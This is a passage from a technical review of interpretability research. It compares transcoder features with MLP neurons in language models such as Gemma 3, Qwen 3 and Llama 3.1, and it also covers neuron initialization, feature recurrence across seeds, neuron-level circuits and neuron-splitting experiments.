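where zⱼ is the feature's activation, y the layer's output and b the transcoder's constant. This is an average of the layer's outputs, weighted by how active the feature is. It includes the outgoing vector of the source neuron, but also those of all the other neurons that tend to be active on the same inputs. A feature can therefore start from one neuron's incoming direction and learn to write something quite different from what that neuron writes.

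Even if each copy of a neuron had its share of the outgoing vector, the TopK rule would prevent an exact start, because it keeps only the k largest activations and many of those would be copies of the same neuron. With 262,144 features and 20,480 signed neurons, each signed neuron has 12.8 copies on average, so at k = 64 the transcoder would reproduce the contributions of about five signed neurons and omit the rest.

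Shabalin and Piotrowski's TopK training starts with k = 256 and lowers it to 32 between steps 1,500 and 10,000, out of 15,000. The k active units can include all the copies of about 20 signed neurons at first, but of only two or three by the end. The pressure to separate the copies or silence most of them therefore grows during training.

### Results of neuron initialization

In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with about 262,000 features, neuron initialization made the features much more similar to neurons. The share of features whose encoder had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to some neuron rose from 11% to 92%. The share for decoders rose from 12% to 93%, even though the decoders started at zero. The aligned features accounted for 95% of total activation, up from 65%.

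A stricter test gives a different picture. In a comparison with 32 active features, Shabalin and Piotrowski also counted the features whose encoder and decoder both closely matched the same neuron:

| Layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, k = 32 | Random start | Neuron initialization |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder and decoder both match a neuron | 8% | 30% |
| FVU | 0.195 | 0.209 |
| KL divergence | 1.29 | 1.16 |
| Jacobian similarity to the layer | 0.225 | 0.238 |

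Almost all the neuron-initialized features passed on the encoder side, but about 69% of all features failed because of their decoders. This is hard to reconcile with the 93% of decoders above 0.5. Either most decoders are only just above that level, or the two results come from transcoders with different settings. Features that start from neurons don't move far during training, so the source neuron usually remains the closest one. The 92% encoder figure therefore mostly measures how much of the starting point survived training.

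The effects on performance were small and mixed. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that neuron initialization reaches the same loss faster, but in this comparison its final reconstruction error was slightly higher. The replacement model's predictions and its responses to small changes in the input were closer to the original model's.

They repeated the comparison at several widths and sparsity levels on Gemma 3 4B and Qwen 3 4B, with three random seeds each. The share of features matching a neuron on both sides rose in every setting, including a separate codebase with JumpReLU. Neuron initialization also considerably reduced the number of dead features when fewer than 64 features were active (k < 64). At other settings, there were few dead features to prevent. With a random start and 262,144 features, only about 1% were silent on a test sample at k = 64, and about 6% at k = 32. With a million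 features and k = 32, about a quarter were silent.

The improvement probably occurs because a feature that starts in a neuron's direction is more likely to be among the top k on some inputs and so receive updates. The model has already adapted to that direction, and neurons occasionally activate far above their usual level. A random direction seldom produces an unusually high activation, so a feature that starts in one may never be among the top k.

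### A layer with almost no spare copies

Competition between copies could explain why so many decoders fail to match. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tried a case with hardly any copies, a layer of the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The layer's experts have 131,584 neurons in total, so a transcoder with 262,144 features has about one for each signed neuron and could in principle represent them all.

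With a random start, 15.8% of features matched a neuron on both sides, and 25.6% of neurons had a matching feature. Neuron initialization raised these figures to 30.7% and 44.0%. The random choice of source neurons explains only some of the neurons left without a match. If each feature picks a signed neuron independently, about 14% of neurons are never picked in either sign, so 86% could have had a match. Many of the features that failed to match kept their source's encoder direction, but their decoders never came close to the neuron's outgoing vector. The main cause here may be the limit of 32 active features, because a feature that has to stand in for several active neurons does better by writing their combined output. Crowding by copies can't be the main cause.

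The starting point also affected which neurons the transcoder represented. With a random start, it mainly represented neurons that were often active. How often a neuron's feature was active predicted whether the neuron was represented, with an AUC of 0.79 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). With neuron initialization, the AUC fell to 0.63, so rarely active neurons were more likely to keep a feature than with a random start.

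### Neurons that reappear from a random start

Training can also recover the original neurons from a random start. In one informal experiment, a researcher trained a ReLU layer to imitate the second MLP layer of a small model that writes children's stories. The new layer had four times as many neurons, random initial weights and an L1 penalty on its activations. After training, 29% of its neurons (about one per original neuron) had outgoing vectors very similar to those of original neurons. These "neuron simulators", as the researcher called them, were active much more often than the other new neurons and were no easier to interpret than the originals.

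Only the simulators' outgoing vectors matched well. Their incoming vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.15 to those of the neurons they imitated, even though the activations could be almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99 in one pair. With neuron initialization, the encoders matched instead, and the decoders often didn't.

The researcher trained a single neuron to imitate another on random inputs with 1,000 entries. The outgoing vector converged quickly. The incoming vector stayed at a similarity of about 0.3 when outgoing vectors were limited to a length of at most 1, and converged slowly without that limit. However, slow learning can't fully explain the mismatch between incoming vectors in the story model. If inputs varied equally in all directions, two linear readings with a cosine similarity of 0.15 would have a correlation of only 0.15. The activations agree so closely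 that most of the difference between the incoming vectors must lie along directions in which the real inputs hardly vary.

Correcting weights along such directions would barely reduce the loss, so training leaves them near their initial values. In a randomly initialized layer, this can hide a copy, because its incoming vector looks unlike the original's. In a neuron-initialized transcoder, a feature may instead keep a high similarity to its source because of weights that barely affect it, even though the weights that matter have changed.

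The number of simulators also depends on the activation function and the sparsity penalty. With GELU, the smooth activation function that the story model uses, 70% of the new neurons were simulators, often in groups of two or three for the same original neuron. The rest were almost dead. In a larger story model, another researcher found that simulators became rarer as the L1 penalty increased. They had almost disappeared at the highest setting, where the sparse layers still recovered 81% to 96% of the loss that removing the layer would cause. In the first experiment, increasing the penalty had mainly killed neurons and raised the reconstruction error. So simulators may partly be a sign of a weak sparsity penalty.

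### Starting from another dictionary

Researchers can also start a large dictionary from a smaller one. *Towards Efficient Feature-Splitting* does this with SAEs for the MLP output of a one-layer language model. One feature in a 512-feature SAE was active on hyphens in many contexts, such as "long-standing" and "8-speed". The goal was to train a 4,096-feature SAE with a narrower feature for hyphens after words that express a number, as in "multi-millionaire".

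Starting from the 512-feature SAE's weights lowered the loss and sped up training, but it didn't reliably split the hyphen feature. Training only on data selected because it activated that feature, about 72% of the original dataset, was more reliable. With the ordinary loss, six of seven 4,096-feature SAEs trained on this data split the feature, including all three that started from random weights. One that started from the smaller SAE needed only 26 million tokens, compared with 2 billion in other runs. The choice of data, rather than the inherited weights, seems to have determined whether the feature split. But the evidence comes from a single feature in a small model, and the one SAE that failed to split it started from inherited weights that had been normalised first.

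In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used an SAE's decoder as the starting dictionary for a dictionary learning method that has no trained encoder. The method alternates between searching for the best sparse combination of dictionary vectors for each input and updating the vectors. They used synthetic data with known features, so they could score how well the method recovered those features, with 1 meaning perfect recovery.

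With 100 true features, starting from the decoder of a TopK SAE gave a score of 0.87 immediately and 0.94 within five rounds of updates. A random start gave 0.30 and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. SAEs with ReLU or JumpReLU gave a smaller early advantage. The starting point did not affect the final score. With 5,000 or more true features, the advantage disappeared, and neither start led to a good dictionary.

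In the small problem, the data were enough for training to reach an equally good dictionary from either start. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, however, the two starts led to transcoders with similar reconstruction errors but very different encoders. The training objective apparently allows many solutions of about the same quality, and 15,000 steps were not enough to remove the influence of the starting point.

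## How many features of ordinary transcoders are copies of neurons?

If a transcoder is initialized from a layer's neurons, its features still resemble those neurons after training, which is weak evidence about what training favours. Random initialization is a better test, because any match must come from training. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for matches in 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In the later layers of most of these models, features that match a single neuron are a small part of the dictionary but account for roughly half of its activity.

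### What counts as a match

Shabalin and Piotrowski noticed the matches while comparing attribution graphs built from transcoder features with graphs built from the layers' own neurons. An attribution graph shows how the units active on one prompt influence one another and the model's next token. Many features had a matching neuron with similar connections, similar top examples and a similar effect on the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski call these neuron features.

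To count neuron features, they compare weights. A feature with encoder e and decoder d is a neuron feature if some neuron i satisfies

cos(e, gᵢ ± uᵢ) > τ and cos(d, ±aᵢ) > τ

with the plus signs for the neuron's positive activations and the minus signs for its negative ones. The threshold τ is 0.6 or 0.7. Such a match can't be an accident, since a random direction in Gemma 3 4B would have a similarity of only about 0.08 to the closest of the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. But it needn't be an exact copy either. At a similarity of 0.7, about half of the vector's squared length still lies outside the neuron's direction.

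In most of the transcoders, the features form a tight cluster that matches single neurons on both sides and a larger cloud that doesn't. The best threshold for separating the two varies from 0.6 to 0.9 between transcoders, so no single threshold suits them all.

A test of activations supports the stricter choice. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 301 features of a public Gemma 3 4B transcoder whose decoders closely matched a neuron, and used the neuron's activation to predict whether the feature was active. The median AUC was 0.977. For encoder similarities above 0.7, the prediction was nearly always right. For similarities between 0.5 and 0.7, the median AUC was only about 0.66, although just 15 features were in that range. Some features that pass a threshold of 0.6 may therefore have nearly the same output direction as a neuron but not be active when the neuron is.

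Neuron features are also more selective than their neurons. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the typical neuron feature was active about a third as often as its neuron ranked among the layer's 32 most active neurons.

### How common neuron features are

These are the shares at a threshold of 0.6, in a layer two thirds of the way through each model:

| Model | Neurons in the layer | Features in the transcoder | Neuron features, share of dictionary | Neuron features, share of activations |
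|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 262,000 | 5.9% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 262,000 | 8.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 262,000 | 15.6% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 262,000 | 37.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 9,728 | 164,000 | 8.0% | 56.1% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 17,408 | 164,000 | 11.8% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 32,000 | 39.4% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 131,000 | 16.2% | 59.2% |

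The last two columns differ so much because neuron features are, on average, active more than ten times as often as other features. A researcher will therefore rarely see one when picking features at random from the dictionary, but will see them constantly when studying the features active on a particular prompt.

Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the rise in neuron features across the Gemma models to the number of neurons, which grows while the transcoder's width stays the same. This can't be the whole explanation, because the 27B model has about three times as many neurons per layer as the 1B model, but its transcoder has more than six times as many neuron features.

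The shares are lower when the threshold is 0.7 and the results are averaged over many layers. In Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up 22% of active features in the first half of the model and 53% in the second half. The second-half share was above 50% for 7 of the 13 transcoders. It was 34% for Llama 3.1 8B and 14% for Qwen 3 1.7B, down from 26% in Qwen's first half. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider the Qwen transcoders weak. They suggest that neurons in early layers may be more polysemantic, which would make them less useful as features, but they didn't test this.

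Attribution graphs show a similar pattern. At the 0.6 threshold, neuron features made up at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for eight of nine transcoders. In the first third, the share was at most 33%, and it was usually even lower among the most influential nodes.

### Extra width rarely goes to second copies

A Gemma 3 4B transcoder with 262,000 features has room for about 13 copies of each signed neuron. In the public transcoder for layer 22, neurons with a match have a median of only 2 neuron features and a mean of 2.5, usually one for each sign and occasionally a second copy.

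Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained their own TopK transcoders for this layer, with 64 active features and widths from 32,000 to a million. They counted the neurons whose outgoing vector had a similarity of at least 0.7 to some feature's decoder, ignoring encoders. The share of such neurons rose from 78% at the smallest width to 93% at 256,000 features, then stopped rising.

The number of neuron features, which must match on both sides, grew from about 8,100 to 14,200 over the same range. That increase was less than 3% of the roughly 229,000 features added to the dictionary. At a million features, the number of neuron features fell to 11,500. So an ordinary wide transcoder is very different from a layer expanded by copying, as one would expect from TopK.

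The count misses copies that have moved away from their neuron. A feature that specialises in some of a neuron's inputs could drop below 0.7, and Shabalin and Piotrowski note that TopK transcoders have many features that nearly qualify. Second copies may also be more common in larger models. The 27B transcoder in the table has about 97,000 neuron features for 43,008 signed neurons, or more than two each, though this is partly due to the lower threshold.

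A missing match doesn't mean that training selected against copying that neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained an ordinary gated MLP, with no sparsity requirement, to imitate layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B. When it had as many neurons as the original, only 72.6% of the original neurons had a match in it at the 0.7 threshold. When it had an eighth as many, only 0.9% of the original neurons had a match, or about 92 of 10,240, yet its FVU was 0.152. For comparison, their sparse transcoder for layer 22, with 256,000 features and 64 active, had an FVU of 0.166. A network can therefore reproduce a layer's output fairly well while copying very few of its neurons, which makes the matches in sparse transcoders more surprising.

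### Responses to small changes

Shabalin and Piotrowski argue that neuron features contain nearly everything a transcoder has learned about the layer's mechanism. Part of their evidence comes from the Jacobian. On a given input, a transcoder's Jacobian is the sum of dⱼeⱼᵀ over its active features, so one can restrict the sum to any group of features and compare the result with the layer's Jacobian.

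In Gemma 3 4B, the neuron features alone matched the layer as well as the whole transcoder did, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3. The other features together scored about 0.05. Across six public transcoders for the 4B, 12B and 27B models, the other features scored around 0.1 in most layers.

A feature that combines several active neurons can score as well on this test as a copy of one neuron, even though the layer's Jacobian is a sum over neurons. Suppose ten equally active neurons have perpendicular incoming vectors and perpendicular outgoing vectors, all of length one. A feature that reads an equal mixture of the ten incoming vectors and writes an equal mixture of the ten outgoing ones has encoder and decoder entries of 1/√10 along each. Its matrix overlaps with each neuron's by 1/10, so its total overlap with the layer's Jacobian is 1, the same as for a copy of one neuron. Mixing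 neurons therefore doesn't explain the low score. If only five of the ten neurons are active, though, the overlap drops to a half, and it drops further if the encoder and decoder mix different neurons.

The neuron features also score low, at 0.3. Keeping the same number of the layer's most active neurons, without training, gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's in late layers. So sparsity alone can't explain the transcoder's poor match.

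The test covers only arbitrarily small changes to the input. A feature could correctly predict the effect of replacing one word with another even if its slope is wrong at either word. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't check larger interventions, and they split the Jacobian in this way only for JumpReLU transcoders. If Olah is right that a layer's Jacobian includes side effects of superposition, the test will also underrate features that leave them out.

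### Recurrence across training runs

If a feature reflects something in the layer or its data, a second training run should find it again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their random seed. They counted a feature as recurring if the other run had a feature with a similarity above 0.7 on both the encoder and the decoder. For layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, with 64 active features, they found:

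| Dictionary size | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both | Recurring but not neuron features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 2,200 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 3,400 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 5,400 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 7,800 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 11,500 |

About nine in ten neuron features recurred at every width, but only about 3% of the other features recurred at a width of 256,000. The million-feature dictionary had 22,000 recurring features, only slightly more than the layer's 20,480 signed neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that further widening is unlikely to find many more stable features.

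The last column (the second minus the fourth), however, shows that recurring features that match no neuron became five times as common across the sweep. At a million features, they outnumbered those that matched one. They remain a tiny part of the dictionary, but their number keeps growing as the dictionary gets wider.

### Movement away from the random start

The third piece of evidence is how far each encoder moved during training. In TopK transcoders with 262,000 features, the encoders of neuron features ended almost perpendicular to their random starting directions. The encoders of the other features had a median similarity of 0.48 to their starting directions. Their similarities were spread almost evenly over the whole range, with many above 0.8. Neuron features are active more often and so receive more updates, but this didn't fully account for the difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski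 infer that the other features are somewhat arbitrary and depend on where they started.

They describe the Jacobian, recurrence and movement results as independent evidence, but the last two overlap. Suppose two runs learn the same encoder direction for a feature, but each encoder also keeps part of its own random start. If each has a similarity of c to its start, and the starts are perpendicular to each other and to the learned direction, the two encoders have a similarity of

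1 − c²

This is below the recurrence threshold of 0.7 whenever c exceeds about 0.55. Given the spread of similarities, a large minority of the other features could not have counted as recurring, whatever they had learned.

What remains of the random initial weights may also be harmless if it lies along directions in which the inputs hardly vary, as it seemed to in the neuron simulators. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that their definition of neuron features isn't robust, since these leftover weights can hide a feature's match with a neuron.

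Their JumpReLU transcoders support this concern. The JumpReLU code initializes wide dictionaries with much shorter encoder vectors, about 0.1 long instead of 0.58, so less of the initialization can survive training. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 features recurred across seeds and only about 13,000 were neuron features, so at least 54,000 recurring features matched no neuron. A TopK transcoder from the same code had 28,000 recurring features and 14,000 neuron features, so both the code and the activation rule seem to matter. In the one JumpReLU run with saved starting weights, which used the longer encoder vectors, most live features had turned far from their initial directions, whether or not they matched a neuron.

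Shabalin and Piotrowski leave explaining these recurring features to future work. The features are a serious exception to the claim that only neuron features are stable. It is still unclear what they represent, because the shape of the data can lead two runs to the same feature even if the layer has no corresponding part. Neuron features have the advantage of matching something in the original network that the second training run did not help produce.

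### Removing the addition features

An experiment on arithmetic tested whether neuron features serve the same function as the neurons they copy. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, which all write into a small subspace of the layer's output. Setting these neurons to zero lowers the model's accuracy on addition problems from about 94% to 23.6%.

Shabalin and Piotrowski searched public transcoders for features that write into the same subspace. The widest dictionary, with 131,000 features, had 87. Of these, 63 had a decoder similarity above 0.7 to one of the addition neurons, and they were active on similar pairs of numbers. The other 24 matched less well, and only 10 of them were active on addition problems at all. To test a group of features, the researchers subtracted its contribution from the layer's output:

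| Features removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| None | 94.3% |
| The 63 that match a neuron closely | 75.2% |
| All 87 | 30.6% |

The 24 weaker matches seem to have some effect, since in the table removing all 87 features was 45 percentage points worse than removing only the other 63. This makes it hard to accept Shabalin and Piotrowski's view that the 24 are artifacts of incomplete training. They based that view on removing the 24 alone, which had no noticeable effect even when they subtracted four times the features' contribution.

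The two groups may instead back each other up. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found this kind of redundancy among neurons of the same model. Six neurons in six layers make the model follow the word "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. With nearly all the other neurons in those layers switched off, removing any one of the six barely changed the predictions (a KL divergence of at most 0.07), but removing all six gave a divergence of 4.56. Testing units one at a time, or in small groups, can therefore make necessary parts look useless.

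A second case study concerned features that track a character's position in a line of text. Of the eight clearest such features in layer 20 of Gemma 3 4B, seven followed the activity of a single neuron. Under a looser criterion, 142 features across all layers tracked position, but only 27 had an encoder similar to a neuron's.

### Neurons as parts of circuits

If the most active features of a transcoder are mostly neurons, a researcher might do as well without the transcoder. The original argument against using neurons was practical, because, as Dunefsky and colleagues pointed out, an SAE feature typically combines extremely many of them, which makes circuits through an MLP layer intractably large. Gradients can simplify the analysis, but they describe a connection on only one input, whereas a transcoder's weights describe it for every input.

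In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits made of neurons have to be large. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like" and measured its preference between "does" and "do" as the next word. They ranked all units by their estimated effect on this preference, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average activations. A circuit is faithful if the model still prefers the right verb after this step, and complete if removing the circuit instead eliminates that preference.

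Circuits of about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures, which makes them about the same size as circuits of SAE features. Arora and colleagues give two reasons why neurons had looked much worse in earlier comparisons. First, those studies treated the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as neurons, instead of the activations inside the layer, which are the units that pass through the nonlinearity. Switching to those activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. Second, the earlier studies used a worse method of estimating each unit's effect. A better method, which treats the nonlinearities as constant multipliers on a given input, closed the remaining gap.

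In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The resulting circuit had 257 neurons, and the researchers selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These formed groups for Dallas, Texas, states, capitals, naming a capital and naming Austin, the same steps that Anthropic had found with cross-layer transcoders in a different model. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name other states' capitals. On most of 50 such questions, changing the strength of a single neuron changed the answer from the capital to the state.

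These results weaken the claim that neurons are unusable as units of analysis, but they don't show that neurons are better than transcoder features. The verb comparison used SAEs, not transcoders, and the circuits hold for particular inputs, so Dunefsky and colleagues' argument about connections still applies. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to understand easily.

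Shilov and colleagues tested how much of a model's behaviour small groups of neurons can explain. They analysed 10 million texts to find neurons that tended to matter together, which gave thousands of groups of up to 128 neurons. They then tested the groups on new prompts. A group passed if, in some set of layers, removing it changed the prediction substantially but removing nearly all the other MLP neurons changed it little. On 10.3% of prompts, some group passed in at least one layer, compared with 3% for random groups. The remaining prompts may rely on computations spread over many neurons, or the search may have missed the right groups. The search covered only the last token of each prompt, for example, and assigned each neuron to a single group at each level of detail.

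### Are neurons as interpretable?

Ye and colleagues compared neurons, SAEs and transcoders on a standard set of automated tests and found mostly small differences. In one test, similar to that of Paulo and colleagues, a language model predicts a unit's activity from a description. Transcoder features in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B scored 0.79 and neurons scored 0.71. Keeping only the ten most active neurons on each token raised the neurons' score to 0.77. The methods may differ more than these scores suggest, because a randomly initialized network scored 0.68.

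When a person judged 50 units of each kind without knowing their source, transcoders had a clear lead:

| Units | Surface pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Neurons, ten most active only | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| SAE features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

Most of the lead came from surface patterns, such as a particular word or punctuation mark. One of the researchers did the judging, and 50 units is a small sample, so the differences in the "concept" column mean little.

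Ye and colleagues also compared decoder directions in this layer. Of 16,384 transcoder features, 66% had a similarity below 0.3 to every neuron, and only 3.2% had one above 0.9. This is compatible with what Shabalin and Piotrowski found, although it looks like the opposite. Ye and colleagues' earlier comparison used a much stricter threshold and counted each feature once, however often it was active. It also used the highest similarity rather than the highest absolute value, so a feature that copied a neuron's negative activations would have counted as unmatched.

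Ye and colleagues suggest that the transcoder may have separated neurons into simpler parts to produce the unmatched features, or it may have created features that the layer doesn't have. How interpretable the features are doesn't show which explanation is right, since a researcher found a clear pattern in 23 of 50 features that matched a neuron and in 20 of 43 that didn't.

How interpretable a neuron seems also depends on which of its activations one examines. Shabalin and Piotrowski showed a language model ten examples for each of two units and asked which unit a further example belonged to. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features when the examples included only the strongest activations, but their scores fell noticeably more than the features' scores when the examples covered the whole range. Dictionary features have the same weakness to some degree. *Binary Sparse Coding for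 Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports that many SAE features are interpretable only when strongly active.

### Predictions and reconstruction

In Gemma 3 4B, pruned neurons gave a lower KL divergence than transcoders only after Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a linear map with about 6.6 million weights for each layer. When they kept the most active neurons in each layer and removed the rest, without training a map, the KL divergence was high and the FVU was above 1.

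These maps were trained partly to lower the KL divergence itself, whereas transcoders normally train only on reconstruction. The GPT-2 experiment described earlier showed that fine-tuning on a model's predictions also helps transcoders, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from the training objective. The map also changes each neuron's output vector. With a map W, neuron i contributes a multiple of Waᵢ instead of aᵢ, so the corrected model no longer consists of the original neurons alone.

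Extending the correction, first with a direct linear path from the layer's input and then with an extra learned contribution for each active neuron, lowered the FVU but hardly changed the KL divergence. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour.

The ranking was different under the replacement score, which is the share of influence in an attribution graph that runs through the chosen units rather than through error terms. With 10 to 100 active units per token, Google DeepMind's public transcoders scored higher than neurons, but the researchers' own TopK transcoders did not.

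### Word pairs that neurons miss

Transcoders have their clearest advantage over neurons on narrow patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security" and "prime factors", and searched the first six layers for the transcoder feature and the neuron that best detected each pair. The comparison texts included each word without the other, so a feature or neuron that responded to just one of the words would make mistakes. In Gemma 3 4B, the text that most strongly activated the chosen feature contained the word pair for 75.6% of the pairs, compared with none for the chosen neuron.

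This advantage depends heavily on how the transcoder was trained. For Qwen 3 4B, neurons found 0.6% of the pairs by this measure, an ordinary TopK transcoder found 2.6%, and a version trained so that the first part of its dictionary also had to work alone found 21.7%. Having more neurons may also help. Single neurons found 20.1% in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 90,000 neurons in its routed experts per layer.

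The information is present in the dense models' neurons, but no single neuron isolates it. A classifier that combined eight neurons from one layer of Gemma 3 4B detected the pairs with an AUC of at least 0.98. It is harder to establish whether the model itself treats "social security" as a unit, because a classifier can pick out a combination that no later layer uses. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain about this too. Neuron features are also rarest in these early layers, so the match between features and neurons in late layers is a poor guide to the early ones.

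## Does splitting a neuron separate the features it mixes?

Researchers have tried to divide neurons that respond to several unrelated things into neurons with one meaning each. They have given networks more neurons, divided the weights of trained neurons, and copied a trained layer and pruned each copy for different inputs. The resulting parts are usually more selective. But networks often improve about as much when the division is random, so better performance after a split is weak evidence that the parts are meaningful.

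### More neurons in toy models

The idea that extra width reduces polysemanticity goes back at least to *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger, 2022). Each input in their experiments contained about eight of 512 possible features. A fixed random matrix compressed the features into 64 numbers, and a network with one layer of ReLU neurons had to recover all 512. Jermyn et al. measured a neuron's selectivity by presenting each feature alone and dividing the neuron's strongest activation by the sum of all its activations. They called a neuron monosemantic if this ratio was above 0.999.

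In Jermyn and colleagues' experiments, wider networks had more monosemantic neurons. The loss fell with width until there were as many neurons as features. Beyond that point, extra neurons mainly increased the number of monosemantic ones. They tentatively concluded that polysemanticity is a response to having too few neurons.

But width alone didn't guarantee this. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features each had a single monosemantic neuron. At low rates, many neurons responded to a large fraction of the features. Starting the biases at about −1 instead of zero produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate tested. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites a related finding by Lecomte and colleagues that the initial weights can make neurons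 polysemantic even in a network with enough capacity.

On this task, networks with separate features didn't have a lower loss than networks with mixed ones, and the starting point determined whether a network learned separate or mixed features. On a second task, which required the absolute value of each feature, the more monosemantic networks did have a lower loss.

In the network trained at the highest rate, five features had two monosemantic neurons each. The 64 numbers mix all the features, so a feature can seem present when it isn't, and two neurons together could distinguish a real feature from interference better than one. A researcher who described each neuron by the feature that activates it would give both the same description and miss the difference in what they do.

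Jermyn and colleagues also tried to reduce the compute that wide layers need by leaving out random connections from the start of training, but leaving out even a modest number raised the loss considerably.

### Dividing a neuron's incoming weights

In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) had more success by removing connections after training. They trained a small classifier almost to convergence, then replaced each neuron with two or four sub-neurons. Each sub-neuron received a separate subset of the original neuron's incoming weights, with no shared inputs, and kept the original's bias and full outgoing weights. They then deleted the smallest weights until the network had as many nonzero weights as before the split, and trained it further.

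Unlike exact copying, this procedure changes what the network computes. Suppose a ReLU neuron has incoming weights (2, −1), no bias and an outgoing weight of 1. On the input (1, 1), it computes 2 − 1 = 1. After the split, one sub-neuron has the weight 2 and the other has −1. The first outputs 2 and the second outputs 0, so their sum is 2. The negative contribution can no longer cancel part of the positive one, because the two are now added only after the ReLU. Further training therefore has to repair the function as well as improve it, and the resulting sub-neurons don't necessarily compute parts of what the original neuron computed.

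Kong and colleagues first used a task with known features, in which the network had to decide whether a logical formula was true. The formula had eight clauses of four variables each, with no variable shared between clauses, and it was true if all the variables in at least one clause were true. They treated each clause as a feature. An informed split kept all the inputs of a clause in the same sub-neuron, while a random split ignored the clauses.

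A random split can destroy a neuron that already detects a clause. If the variables are 0 or 1, a neuron with weights of 1 on the four inputs and a bias of −3 is active only when all four are true. If two sub-neurons each get two of these inputs and keep the bias of −3, neither can have a pre-activation above −1, so both are always inactive. An informed split puts all four weights in one sub-neuron, which still detects the clause.

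### Random splits do almost as well

These are some of the test accuracies, with equal total training for the split and unsplit networks:

| Task | Neurons before the split | No split | Informed split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with eight clauses | 8 | 78.7% | 99.4% | 88.7% |
| The same, with a trained layer before the classifier | 8 | 80.2% | 85.7% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-100 images, fixed CLIP vectors | 4 | 32.7% | 50.8% | 51.3% |
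| | 64 | 78.6% | 78.8% | 78.8% |
| ImageNet-100 images, fixed CLIP vectors | 3 | 38.5% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-100 images, jointly trained image network | 8 | 1.0% | 42.3% | 14.9% |
| | 16 | 13.8% | 50.4% | 50.0% |

CLIP is an OpenAI model that turns an image into a vector, which the small network had to classify. The informed split used the true clauses only in the first row. In the other rows, it grouped inputs with similar patterns of weights in the trained network.

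On the plain formula, the random split achieved about half of the informed split's improvement. On the fixed image vectors, it improved accuracy as much as the informed split or slightly more, so accuracy alone couldn't have shown whether the grouping method had found the true features of the images. Kong and colleagues acknowledge that it probably hadn't.

The large gap with eight neurons and a jointly trained image network is an exception. The unsplit network did no better than guessing among the 100 classes in that setting, so the informed split probably grouped weights that contained little information about the classes. Its advantage is therefore hard to attribute to separating mixed features. The gap nearly disappeared when the image network passed on 256 numbers instead of 512 (48.4% for the informed split and 47.9% for the random one).

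Kong and colleagues explain the success of random splits by counting collisions. A collision occurs when one neuron receives every input of two different clauses. In an unsplit network, every neuron has a collision for every pair of clauses. If each sub-neuron receives a random half of the inputs, it gets all eight inputs of a given pair with probability about 1/256. Splitting doubles the number of neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls to about 1/128 of what it was.

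However, a random split also breaks up clauses. Splitting 32 inputs into equal halves at random keeps a given clause's four inputs together only about 10% of the time. With eight original neurons, each split independently, about 43% of clauses would have no sub-neuron that receives all four inputs. This could explain why knowing the clauses helped so much on the plain formula. The information in an image vector may be spread over many entries, so it matters less which ones stay together.

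### What the polysemanticity measures capture

Kong and colleagues also measured how much the features interfered with one another. If Wᵢ is the vector of weights from feature i to all the neurons, the feature's capacity is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The capacity is 1 if Wᵢ is perpendicular to every other feature's vector, and ½ if it equals one other vector and is perpendicular to the rest. Another measure was the average cosine similarity between the neurons' weight vectors, where lower values indicate less overlap.

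For the eight-clause formula, total capacity was 3.9 without a split, 7.0 with the informed split and 6.8 with the random one. The average cosine similarity was 0.29, 0.15 and 0.17, respectively. By these measures, a random split reduces polysemanticity almost as much as one that follows the true features.

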